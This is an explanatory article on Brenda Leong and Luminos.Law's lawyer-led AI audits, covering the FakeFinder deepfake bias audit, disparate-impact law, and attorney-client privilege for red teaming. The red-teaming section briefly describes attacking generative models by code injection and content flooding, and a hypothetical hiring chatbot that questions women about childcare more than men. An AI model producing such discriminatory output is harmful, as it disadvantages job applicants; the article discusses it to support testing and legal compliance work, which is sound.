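# Brenda Leong and Luminos.Law's lawyer-led AI audits and bias testing

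## Brenda Leong and a law firm run by lawyers and data scientists

Brenda Leong is an American lawyer who directs the AI Division of ZwillGen, a technology law firm in Washington, D.C. The division's lawyers and data scientists work together to test clients' AI systems for bias, try to provoke harmful output from chatbots and other generative models, and write policies for governing the AI that companies build or buy. Leong joined ZwillGen in January 2025, when it took over Luminos.Law, a small firm where she was managing partner. Andrew Burt, a lawyer, and Patrick Hall, a data scientist, had founded that firm to work only on AI and data analytics.

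When a law firm does the testing, the standards come from the law, at least where there is law to apply, and the client may be able to keep the results from people who might sue it. Leong argues for using legal standards, while critics mostly object to the confidentiality.

### The basic terms

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system against a stated standard, such as a law, a company's own policy or a technical benchmark.

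Many audits include a bias test, which statistically compares a system's results or errors across demographic groups. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The tester has to work out whether a gap that size matters and whether chance alone could have produced it.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or unlawful output to find its faults. It suits generative models, which can produce almost anything and so have no short list of outcomes to count. ZwillGen's page describing this practice, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists problems including illegal activities, hate speech, privacy harms, security attacks and hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

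Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, gives companies a reason to be nervous about testing. If a company tests its own model and records that it disadvantages Black applicants, the applicants' lawyers may later get that record.

Attorney-client privilege is an exception to that duty, so nobody has to disclose confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. A privileged audit is run by or for lawyers so that its findings fall under this rule. The company can still waive, or lose, the protection, usually by sharing the material too widely.

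### How the firm came about

Leong served in the US Air Force before she worked in privacy law, and earned her law degree from George Mason University in 2014, according to ZwillGen's *Brenda Leong*. She then became senior counsel and director of AI and ethics at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data governance for new technologies. There she focused on biometrics, especially facial recognition.

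The forum was already working with Burt and Hall's firm while she was there. In October 2021 the two organizations published *Five Things Lawyers Need to Know About AI* by Agarwal, Hall and colleagues (2021); Leong was one of the four authors. That December the *ABA Journal*, the magazine of the American Bar Association, ran a shorter version by Leong and Hall, *5 things lawyers should know about artificial intelligence*, with a byline that still listed her at the forum. A year later she was a partner at the firm, as Murph (2022) reported in *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*, an interview for the D.C. Bar, so she must have joined in 2022 or, at the earliest, in the last days of 2021.

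The firm was then called BNH.AI, after "Burt and Hall". Burt had been a special adviser in the FBI's cyber division and was chief legal officer of Immuta, the data governance company that incubated the new firm. Hall had worked on machine learning at the software companies SAS and H2O.ai. Both kept their other jobs at first, according to Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*. Burt (2026), in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, dates the founding to 2019, and the firm launched publicly in early 2020. Burt told VentureBeat, in *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI*, that the early clients mostly wanted help before anyone had sued them. They wanted to know what could go wrong with a system, or how to stop what was already going wrong.

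Hall could not have owned part of the firm in most of the United States. Most jurisdictions follow the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers and non-lawyers from owning law firms. The District of Columbia's Rule 5.4(b) has allowed an exception since 1991, under conditions that Soysal, Mason and Carroll (2026) describe in *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules*. The firm's sole purpose must be to provide legal services, and it cannot have passive investors. A non-lawyer owner must do professional work that helps the firm provide those services, follow the lawyers' rules of conduct and not interfere with the lawyers' judgment. The lawyer partners are liable for the non-lawyer's ethical conduct.

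Those conditions fit the firm's later use of privilege rather well. Under the rule, a firm with Hall as a co-owner could not sell model testing as a separate technical product. His statistical work had to help the firm give legal advice, which is also what makes a communication privileged. In April 2026, the D.C. Bar proposed loosening the rule so that legal services need only be such a firm's "principal" purpose, provided that its other services are law-related. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2026) invited comments on the proposal until August 12.

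Leong told Murph in December 2022 that the District was the only US jurisdiction to allow "co-equal ownership" of a law firm by non-lawyers. Burt had said much the same at BNH.AI's launch, when it was correct, but it was out of date by 2022. Utah had opened an experimental program in 2020, as APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who work on professional ethics, noted in a letter. Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 with effect from January 1, 2021, and began licensing firms with non-lawyer owners. Because Arizona removed the ban itself, a lawyer and a data scientist could also have co-owned a firm there as equals, with outside investors. By April 2026 the state had approved more than 150 applications from non-lawyers to start law firms, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

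The Washington firm had written software for its own audits, and Burt wanted to sell that software widely. But the firm was small and could not accept outside capital, he told the privacy professionals' association IAPP. So in 2023 he and Mike Schiller, who had worked at Immuta, set up a separate company, Luminos.AI. It raised $1.7 million that year in a round led by the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, and launched publicly in April 2024 with a "bias calculator" and a tool that writes compliance documents, according to Dino (2024), in *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm*.

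The law firm had changed its name from BNH.AI to Luminos.Law by the time of the spin-off. *Audits of AI Systems*, a set of conference slides by Leong and Rice from May 2023, still used the old name. Burt was still managing partner in April 2024, so Leong took over after that and held the post for well under a year before the sale.

ZwillGen closed its purchase of Luminos.Law on December 31, 2024, and announced it on January 8, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025) reports that ZwillGen acquired the firm's lawyers, data scientists, technology and "proprietary processes" for an undisclosed price. Leong wanted more resources and a wider range of AI work. Marc Zwillinger, the former federal cybercrime prosecutor who co-founded ZwillGen, wanted a testing capacity that his firm lacked. He told Andrews, in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*,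 that he expected regulators to ask whether companies could back up their claims about their AI. (Andrews mistakenly calls Leong a co-founder of Luminos.Law, which Burt and Hall founded.) The deal did not include Luminos.AI, but the two companies have since sold joint products, beginning with the ZwillGen Law Library in July 2025.

### What Leong counts as an audit

Leong defines an audit most clearly in the 2023 slides she wrote with Tatiana Rice, a senior policy counsel at the Future of Privacy Forum. They describe it as "official tracking of adherence to policy, regulation, or law", conducted by independent third parties who may be internal or external. It should be transparent and fair, and the auditors should report to the public, regulators or a company's internal overseers, depending on the audit's purpose.

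The terms "third parties" and "internal" seem to conflict. The definition most naturally means that auditors must be independent of the people who built the model, so a bank's own audit department could qualify. A law firm hired by the developer would also qualify, as an external auditor, although critics doubt that a firm with a duty of loyalty to its client is independent in the way that matters. The definition also does not require publication. An audit still counts if only a company's internal overseers read it, and the readership of a privileged audit is usually about that small.

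Leong and Rice put audits last among three lines of defense, an idea they trace to the military. Careful model development comes first, then rigorous validation, and then audit together with governance and process controls. They quote the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in which the regulator tells banks that model risk "cannot be eliminated" and so must be managed by other means, such as limiting a model's use and continuing to monitor it. Their example of a failure is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Federal investigators found an immature safety culture and software that did not account for jaywalkers. Such an omission is a development fault that validation should have caught. An auditor can find it too, but only after it has been built into the product.

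The slides also work through a bias audit of FakeFinder, a set of deepfake detectors, and close with two questions. The first is what standard to audit against, and Leong and Rice answer with legal and industry standards. They have less of an answer to the second, "Who audits the auditors?" They observe that audits are becoming part of regulatory and legal oversight, citing mainly New York City's Local Law 144, which they call the first formal AI audit law. It requires employers who use automated hiring tools to bring in an external auditor and publish the results.

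### Why put lawyers and data scientists together

The argument for joint teams starts with how machine learning works. A model finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, so its decisions are probabilistic, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that even a perfectly designed system will eventually get a case wrong. Since the standard can't be zero errors, somebody has to decide which errors are tolerable and how unevenly they may fall on different groups. A data scientist can measure the gap between two groups very precisely, but can't determine from the measurement how large a gap is too large.

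Agarwal and colleagues look to anti-discrimination law for that answer. They concede that this law is imperfect and that data scientists may find it burdensome, but say it offers "some answers in a space where answers are very hard to find". They add that researchers often publish fairness methods and open-source tools without seriously considering the applicable law. A company could therefore pass every test in a popular software package and still have nothing that would persuade a court.

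The lawyers need the data scientists just as much. A model's performance declines as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, so last year's legal sign-off may not hold for the system as it runs now. High accuracy on a public benchmark often does not carry over to live data. A lawyer who does not know this may accept the wrong evidence. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise attorneys to join the development of any system whose decisions could be discriminatory under the law, and to write the templates in which engineers document their tests.

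It is hard to get lawyers and data scientists to work together. In *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021), Burt described the gap between them as wide and deep. Hall had told him that lawyers feel they have accomplished something if they sit in a room and talk, whereas data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody writes any code.

Leong told Murph that the "first order of business" is to explain that civil rights and anti-discrimination laws still apply when a machine makes the decision. A company must show that its model complies with some fifty years of precedent on employment, finance and housing, but many companies do not know how, or have not realized that they must. The old rules can be quite specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, a lender that turns someone down must send a notice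 explaining why, whether or not an algorithm made the choice.

The claim is weaker outside those three fields, as Leong seems to accept. In June 2025 she told Kevin Werbach, in the episode *Building AI Law Amid Legal Uncertainty* of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, that legal systems had not kept pace with the technology, and that companies should base their governance on existing regulations, industry expectations and an assessment of risk in context. Industry expectations are a much softer standard than a numerical threshold backed by decades of case law. Even where the law is firm, it sets only a minimum. "This is not the ceiling, it's the floor," Burt told the IAPP about legal thresholds. A biased result can do harm without being illegal.

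Even someone who accepts this argument could ask why the data scientists should work for a law firm, since a company could hire a statistician and have its own counsel check the plan. Leong and her co-authors do not compare the two arrangements, and several of them had the law-firm service to sell. Privilege is probably the better reason for putting the whole team inside a law firm, though it concerns the client's exposure in court rather than the quality of the test.

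In *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?*, Leong (2026) applies the same reasoning to her own profession. She tells lawyers that they cannot govern what they do not understand, and that a language model's output is always a prediction, however polished it looks. She worries most about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A lawyer may catch a chatbot's bad answer before using it, but an agent can act on a bad answer before anyone catches it, for instance by filing it with a court. She wants firms to give agents only the access a task needs, require human approval before anything is filed or sent, keep logs, and have a reliable way to shut the system off.

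She finds that lawyers' existing professional duties, like civil rights law, already apply to AI. Bar authorities across the country agree that the duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision apply in full when a lawyer uses AI, and the lawyer cannot pass the responsibility to a vendor or a machine. In one of the 2026 cases she cites, a federal appeals court suspended two attorneys for six months over fabricated citations and their lack of candor when the court asked about them.

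## How the firm tests a model for bias

The firm's clients rarely publish what it finds in their models. The fullest public example of its bias testing is an audit of FakeFinder, a tool that predicts whether a video is a deepfake. IQT Labs built the tool and then audited it between July and September 2021. The lab belongs to In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. According to Fischer in *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Burt's clients often resist audits, and IQT was the only one working so openly.

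Burt and Hall advised the lab on its method, and their firm, then still called BNH.AI, ran the tests. Leong was at the Future of Privacy Forum at the time and took up the example later. The 2023 slides by Leong and Rice reuse the method and results that Hall and Burt had presented to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia as *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*

FakeFinder combines six detector models, including the top five from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Facebook's researchers had reported in April 2021 that those five did worse on some groups, such as people with darker skin. In *AI Assurance*, a series of posts about the audit, Brennen and Ashley wrote that they therefore expected problems. BNH.AI tested two of the five, Selimsef and NTech.

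### From labeled faces to ratios

The videos came from a preview of the contest's dataset. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes about 5,200 videos of 66 paid actors. Some of the videos are real, and in others an actor's face has been replaced with another actor's. The videos had no labels for race or sex, so IQT staff took a small subset and sorted the people in it by hand into legal categories: East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and female or male. In their post on bias, Brennen and Ashley concede that these labels record how the actors looked to the labelers, which may differ from how the actors would describe themselves.

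A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body, and no one had settled which person's race to use when testing for bias. The testers tried each with Selimsef and got similar results, so for NTech they used only the race of the person whose face was shown. The similar results are unsurprising because Facebook had swapped faces between actors who already looked alike, including in skin tone.

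The protected groups were East Asian, Black and South Asian people, and women. The control groups were White people and men. The testers did not look at combinations such as Black women.

For each pair of groups they computed the adverse impact ratio, or AIR. The outcome in this case is a "fake" verdict from the detector:

AIR = share of the protected group's videos flagged as fake ÷ share of the control group's videos flagged as fake

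Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. BNH.AI accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 and treated 0.9 to 1.11 as ideal. The upper limits are the lower ones inverted (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), so a gap counts equally whichever group it favors.

The AIR counts every flag, right or wrong. To compare errors, the testers divided one group's rate by the other's in the same way:

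Error ratio = protected group's error rate ÷ control group's error rate

They did this for the false negative rate (the share of fakes the detector missed) and the false positive rate (the share of real videos it wrongly flagged). They also compared overall accuracy and the corresponding success rates, including the true positive rate (the share of fakes it caught). They applied the same limits to every measure, although regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for selection rates.

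Last came a t-test, which checks whether chance could plausibly explain a gap between two averages:

t = difference between the two groups' average scores ÷ standard error of that difference

The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would tend to produce, given how widely the scores vary and how many there are. The testers called a gap significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They ran the t-test on "true positive scores", apparently the scores the detector gave to fakes it caught. With enough videos, even a trivial gap counts as significant, so the test can't replace the ratios.

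### What the tests found

Hall and Burt published these ratios:

| Groups compared | AIR | Accuracy | True positives | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.012 | 0.394 | 6.438 |
| Black to White | 0.821 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 3.488 | 0.000 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 1.017 | 1.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Female to male | 1.035 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 2.276 | undefined |

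(The last ratio is undefined because the detector wrongly flagged no real videos of men, and nothing can be divided by zero.)

Only the AIR for South Asian faces, 0.694, fell outside the acceptable range. Hall and Burt interpret it to mean that for every 1,000 deepfakes detected with White faces, one should expect 694 with South Asian faces, and Leong and Rice repeat that interpretation. The AIR for Black faces, 0.821, was acceptable but short of ideal.

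The error ratios look much worse. The detector wrongly flagged real videos of East Asian faces 6.438 times as often as real videos of White faces, which IQT reported as "644%". It missed fakes with Black faces 3.488 times as often as fakes with White faces.

The t-tests again flagged different groups. White faces averaged 0.948, compared with 0.964 for East Asian faces and 0.972 for South Asian faces. Both gaps were significant and favored the protected group. Black faces averaged 0.926, but the gap from White faces narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067).

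The 6.438 matches the figure Brennen and Ashley give for NTech on training data, so the tables probably describe that model on videos from the training portion of the dataset. A model usually does better on its training data than on new data. On the test data, NTech's true positive scores differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. The corresponding gaps in Hall and Burt's tables are 2.32% and 0.73%, so an auditor who looked only at the training data would have missed most of the disparity.

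### Where the 0.694 comes from

The figures below are approximate error rates calculated from the published ratios, assuming that all the tables describe one model and one set of videos. Neither IQT nor the firm published these error rates.

A false negative ratio of zero for South Asian faces means that the detector caught 100% of the fakes with those faces. That is 1.020 times the rate for White faces, so the detector caught about 98% (1 ÷ 1.020) of the fakes with White faces and missed about 2%. It missed fakes with Black faces 3.488 times as often, or about 6.8% of the time.

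The false positive rates can be worked out the same way. The detector wrongly flagged no real videos of South Asian people, and Hall and Burt also report that its success rate on real videos was 1.005 times as high for them as for White people. The detector therefore wrongly flagged about 0.5% of real videos of White people and about 3.2% of those of East Asian people.

The detector made no errors on South Asian faces, so the share of South Asian videos it flagged was the share that were fake. If that share was only about 0.7 times the share flagged among White videos, there must have been proportionally fewer fakes among the South Asian videos.

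The accuracy ratios suggest that roughly 80% of the videos of White faces were fake, because overall accuracy on those faces was about 98.3%, much closer to the 98% on fakes than to the 99.5% on real videos. That fits the dataset, for which Dolhansky and colleagues report 0.28 originals for every fake, making 78% of the videos fake. Hall and Burt's slides give the share of fakes as 28%, which doesn't match that ratio.

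| Faces | Fakes missed | Real videos wrongly flagged | Share of videos that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0% | 0.5% | about 80% |
| Black | 6.8% | 0% | about 70% |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 3.2% | about 80% |
| South Asian | 0% | 0% | about 55% |

The share of fakes among Black faces is about 70% whether it is calculated from the AIR or from the accuracy ratio, which is some reason to believe the tables belong together.

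So the four-fifths rule flagged the one group on which the detector made no mistakes and passed the group with the most missed fakes. The detector caught every South Asian deepfake, although Hall and Burt's explanation of the 0.694 suggests that it was overlooking them. The AIR could hardly have revealed the missed fakes with Black faces. If equal shares of the White and Black videos had been fake, the Black-to-White AIR would have been about 0.95, which is within even the ideal range.

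Brennen and Ashley suspected that the low AIR came from too few South Asian examples. They may well be right, though the shortage would have distorted the mix of real and fake videos, not the detector's performance. Dolhansky and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the dataset was South Asian, which would be two of the 66 actors. With so few people, the share of fakes could easily be far from average by chance.

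BNH.AI had told IQT that the data were "fairly balanced", with real and fake videos apparently spread at random across the groups. Chance could have produced shares of 55% and 80%, given two actors, but few people would call those shares balanced. Anyone relying on an AIR should check the shares first, because even a perfect detector will fail the four-fifths rule if fakes make up a far smaller share of one group's videos.

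The error ratios also need careful interpretation. In a subset with 200 real videos of White faces, a false positive rate of 0.5% would be a single video, so the "644%" could be based on a handful of clips. The ratios also depend on whether one counts the fakes caught or the fakes missed. In the same test results, the detector caught fakes with Black faces at 0.951 times the rate for White faces, which is ideal by the firm's limits, and missed them at 3.488 times the rate, which is far outside those limits.

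### Later work with IQT

The firm and IQT built a training exercise on the FakeFinder results. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2023 session at the National Defense University, where military students played an incident response team at an intelligence agency. In the scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent, and the students had to decide whether to trust the verdict of a fictional version of FakeFinder on a video. They passed the intelligence on and turned out to be wrong.

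The article mentions the sixfold false positive ratio without the underlying rates. The detector would still have been right about roughly 97% of real videos with East Asian faces. But nearly all videos in ordinary use are real, as Dolhansky and colleagues point out, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. In 1,000 real videos of each group, the rates above would produce about five false alarms for White faces and 32 for East Asian ones.

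Brennan and colleagues also object to judging such a tool only by domestic civil rights standards. The people in the videos would mostly be foreigners with little recourse under US law, and American racial categories may hide important differences within foreign populations. A detector that fails on certain faces is also unreliable for intelligence work, whether or not anyone could sue over it.

IQT next audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. BNH.AI helped define the categories of bias and plan the tests, according to Brennen in *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa, an large language model*. RoBERTa is a component for building other tools, so the team had to invent a use for it and settled on finding people's names in documents. They replaced the characters' names in 13 English-language novels with names common in other languages and checked how many the model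 still recognized.

RoBERTa recognized names well in nearly every language, which frustrated testers who had expected bias. Its performance dropped only when they tried names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan. The model seemed to rely more on typical fragments of names than on grammar or context. Adding "son" to a Spanish name made it easier for the model to spot, while adding Saisiyat letters made it harder.

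The team had tried over a dozen languages before finding the weakness, and Fischer asks whether an auditor should test all of the world's roughly 7,000. The four-fifths rule doesn't help with that question because it sets a limit on the gap between two groups but doesn't specify which groups to compare.

### Why the firm uses legal thresholds

No discrimination law set a standard for deepfake detectors. Brennen and Ashley borrowed their limits from fields such as housing and fair lending because standards for AI were vague or missing. Fischer reports that Burt, like Agarwal and colleagues, worries about fairness metrics chosen without regard to the law.

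Leong and Rice similarly recommend tests "with legal standing" and warn against thresholds too complex to explain. They would reduce a model's output to a yes-or-no result or a single number, then apply traditional measures. Besides the AIR and the t-test, they list Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples and might have worked better for FakeFinder.

The firm also turned these tests into a free bias calculator called Microwave, which it released ahead of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, as Coyer reported in *Boutique Firm BNH.AI Launches AI Bias Calculator Ahead of New NYC Law*. The choice of metric suited that law because the tables the city requires follow existing federal employment practice.

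Burt's advice to the IAPP, to treat legal thresholds as a minimum and add methods from current research, is sensible for a company that may have to defend itself in court. But the FakeFinder audit supports the extra tests better than it supports the legal one. Any good system should meet a minimum standard, yet FakeFinder failed the four-fifths rule on the faces it handled perfectly. The error ratios exposed the fakes it missed, though Brennen and Ashley describe those results as "largely untested in regulatory or litigation settings".

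### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The legal thresholds are now being challenged. They are part of disparate impact law, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court read this idea into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

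A low AIR has never been enough to win such a case. The plaintiff must also show that a specific practice caused the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful alternative works equally well. If FakeFinder had been a hiring tool, a claim based on the 0.694 figure would probably have failed on causation, since the gap came from the mix of videos.

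In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers to make decisions by race. It would allow disparate impact to be used only to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and would accept nearly any rational business reason as a defense. The opinion is not a court ruling, and it binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out.

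The Education Department also rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) abandoned disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. Three years earlier, Leong and Rice had presented the FTC as an agency that would hold companies accountable for discriminatory outcomes.

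The EEOC planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. It sent the rescission to the White House for review in the fall, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but appears not to have published a final rule by early December. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies will still be able to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII even after the final rule is published. Some states and cities are tightening their own rules, for example by requiring bias audits of hiring tools. Courts may also keep treating the guidelines' principles as persuasive.

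A company still has reason to compute an AIR, but acting on the result has become riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that retrains a hiring model to lift its AIR above 0.8 could be creating evidence against itself. But if the employer leaves the model alone, a rejected applicant could still bring a disparate-impact suit. The National Law Review advises employers to keep testing, but under attorney-client privilege.

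## Red teaming generative AI under attorney-client privilege

Ratios such as the AIR are hard to apply to a chatbot's open-ended answers, so the firm uses red teaming for generative models. Its lawyers help decide which responses the testers should try to provoke.

### Planning the tests

The published account of the method is Burt's *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (2024), written for the *Harvard Business Review*. He summarized it in *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), on the site of the firm, ZwillGen.

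He starts by matching the effort to the risk, with more testing and often outside testers for riskier systems. A liability analysis then guides the test plan. The harms most likely to cause the greatest liability, such as bias and privacy harms, become the testers' "degradation objectives". Testers attack the system by hand and with automated tools, for instance by injecting code or overwhelming it with content.

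Red-teaming objectives have to be specific to the system. A model trained on internet comment boards may learn the commenters' prejudices. ZwillGen says generative AI can create liability for bias in a great many ways, and it tells red teams to rank the fairness issues that matter for their own model.

This makes the plan manageable, but a harm that no law covers tends to rank low, however serious it is. A company that cares about such harms needs another way to put them on the list.

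Burt's last instruction is to document everything. Without standard records, a red team struggles to understand its results and explain them to the engineers who must act on them.

Other law firms sell similar services. DLA Piper, a much larger firm, introduced "legal red teaming" in June 2024 and also uses law and regulation to frame the attacks. The firm's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes the service as a complement to technical testing.

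### The paper trail

A proper red-teaming exercise produces messages between testers, logs of each step, notes on fixes and a final report. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* (August 2024), Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, all then at Luminos.Law, explained that these records can hurt the company if someone later sues. The records may show that the company knew about a flaw, which looks especially bad if it can't show that it did anything about it. Companies therefore have a reason not to write things down, but legal privilege mostly removes that reason.

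The argument is plausible, though the authors offer no data on how often companies hold back. They also say that governments increasingly expect red teaming. Their first example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of certain powerful models to report red-team results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The authors warn that intentional disclosure to regulators can waive privilege, so the revocation also removed one threat to it.

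### What a court would ask

Eichen and colleagues expect a court to ask whether the testing had a legal or a business purpose, and whether the company has already waived privilege.

To decide whether a communication is privileged, most courts look at its main purpose. Testing is most likely to be protected when it checks compliance with a particular law or looks for output that could create liability. For example, a lawyer can judge whether a model's text is "substantially similar" to a copyrighted book. Tests of general performance are harder to protect. Routinely adding lawyers to them may even weaken the company's claim to privilege, because courts have held that ordinary business work does not become privileged just because an attorney took part.

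A company can waive privilege by sharing privileged material with outsiders who do not share its legal interest, or by circulating it too widely within the company. Releasing a summary may also require it to disclose the full report. A court deciding whether fairness requires this would consider whether the company released the summary for tactical advantage, whether it published only favorable findings, and how much detail it revealed.

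Based on these two questions, the authors advise companies to separate legal testing from business testing, preferably with different teams. Outside counsel should run the legal tests or closely manage whoever does. The engagement letter should state that the work supports legal advice, the report should link each finding to a legal risk, and only employees who need the results for their jobs should see them. It is safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible, to regulators or the public.

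They also say that having outside counsel perform the tests gives the "clearest path" to privilege. Their firm sold that service, but the case law suggests they are right.

### A hiring chatbot on two tracks

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that interviews job applicants and recommends some of them to a manager. Under the authors' scheme, the testing might look like this:

| | Business track | Legal track |
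|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the chatbot give accurate answers, stay on topic and cope with long messages? | Does it produce anything that could support a discrimination claim? |
| Testers | The company's engineers or usual vendor | Outside counsel, or a different vendor hired by counsel |
| Contract | Ordinary statement of work | Engagement letter tying the work to legal advice |
| Report | Faults and fixes | Findings linked to particular laws |
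| Readers | Product team | Company lawyers and the few employees handling the legal risk |
| In a lawsuit | Open to discovery | Probably privileged |

The lawyers choose sex discrimination as one objective. The testers write 40 conversations in which an applicant mentions a young child and run each one twice, changing only the applicant's name from a woman's to a man's. The chatbot asks the women about childcare in nine conversations and the men in one. Outside counsel reports that these questions could help a rejected mother sue under Title VII and advises the company to eliminate them before launch.

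The report is probably privileged, but Eichen and colleagues stress that privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If a rejected applicant sues, her lawyer can ask an engineer under oath whether the chatbot questions women about childcare. The engineer must answer truthfully, even if he learned the answer only from the privileged report. Still, her lawyer has to think of the question, and the engineer may not remember the numbers.

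The scheme is weakest when someone has to fix the chatbot. The engineers can't stop the childcare questions without knowing about them, so some of the legal findings must go to the business track. Burt wants thorough records partly so that engineers can use them, and a court may see that as a business purpose.

### What happened to data-breach reports

In 2024 Eichen and colleagues found no ruling on privilege for AI red teaming and wrote that "there are no guarantees." They relied instead on a 2015 decision involving Target, the retailer whose customer data hackers stole in 2013. Target had run one investigation for business reasons and another for its lawyers. Quarles & Brady's *Two-Track Procedure and Use of Outside Counsel Helps Target Preserve Privileged Documents* describes a task force that Target set up for the second investigation to educate the lawyers about the breach. According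 to the law firm Hunton, the court let Target withhold most of the disputed material, but not its chief executive's messages to the board.

Other companies have since tried and failed to protect breach reports. Courts decided some of these cases under the work-product doctrine, a separate rule that protects material prepared because of expected litigation.

Capital One lost a work-product claim in 2020 over a report on its data breach. It already had the security firm Mandiant under contract to investigate breaches. After hackers took data on about 100 million Americans, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new letter with Mandiant for the same services, except that Mandiant would now report to them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) recounts that the bank first paid from a "business critical" budget and later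 reclassified the cost as legal. About 50 employees outside the legal department received the report, as did regulators and an outside auditor. The judge ordered Capital One to produce the report, even though the bank had handed over material from two internal investigations.

A former client sued the law firm Clark Hill after hackers published his confidential information. The firm claimed to have copied Target's two tracks, but in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, Judge Boasberg (2021) found little evidence that the business track had investigated anything. In written answers, the firm said it understood the attack solely through its lawyers and their consultants. It had also shared the consultants' report, which contained pages of advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted the consultants' cybersecurity expertise, and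 rejected both work-product protection and attorney-client privilege. He noted that Target was the only case the firm had cited in which a court applied attorney-client privilege to a similar report, and he declined to say whether that court had been right.

Rutter's, a convenience store chain, also lost on both grounds in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Its outside lawyers had hired the investigators, Kroll, within a day of the first alert. But Kroll's statement of work gave the overall purpose as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data, and how much, which the magistrate judge treated as a factual inquiry. A Rutter's executive had also testified that Kroll would have done the work whether or not anyone sued.

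Much of the advice from Eichen and colleagues would have helped all three companies, and none of these rulings condemns the two-track design. Capital One needed a new vendor or a different scope of work, Clark Hill needed a real business investigation, and Rutter's needed a contract about legal advice. But Eichen and colleagues name only the company that won, which makes the approach look safer than it is.

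A company usually red-teams a model before anyone has a reason to sue, so work-product protection will often be unavailable. That leaves attorney-client privilege. Judges construe it narrowly because, as Boasberg pointed out, the other side can't overcome it by showing a need for the evidence.

The other problem is that red teaming is becoming routine. Boasberg thought Clark Hill would have investigated the breach regardless of any lawsuit, because a firm with sensitive files has to know how hackers got in. Eichen and colleagues say that responsible AI governance "cannot occur" without red teaming. If so, a careful company would red team even without the threat of a lawsuit, and a plaintiff could quote their article to argue that the tests had an ordinary business purpose.

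Luminos.Law's data scientists worked inside the law firm, so the client didn't need to bring in an outside consultant. This partly addressed the privilege question, but a judge could still ask whether the client was paying for the lawyers' advice or the data scientists'.

### Rulings on AI test records

Courts have ruled on several sets of AI test records. On October 1, 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over a spreadsheet in which employees had recorded prompts to a ChatGPT model and evaluated its responses. OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had asked for the work to help with copyright compliance. Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that the spreadsheet had no privilege label and no comments from counsel. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but that was not enough to establish privilege.

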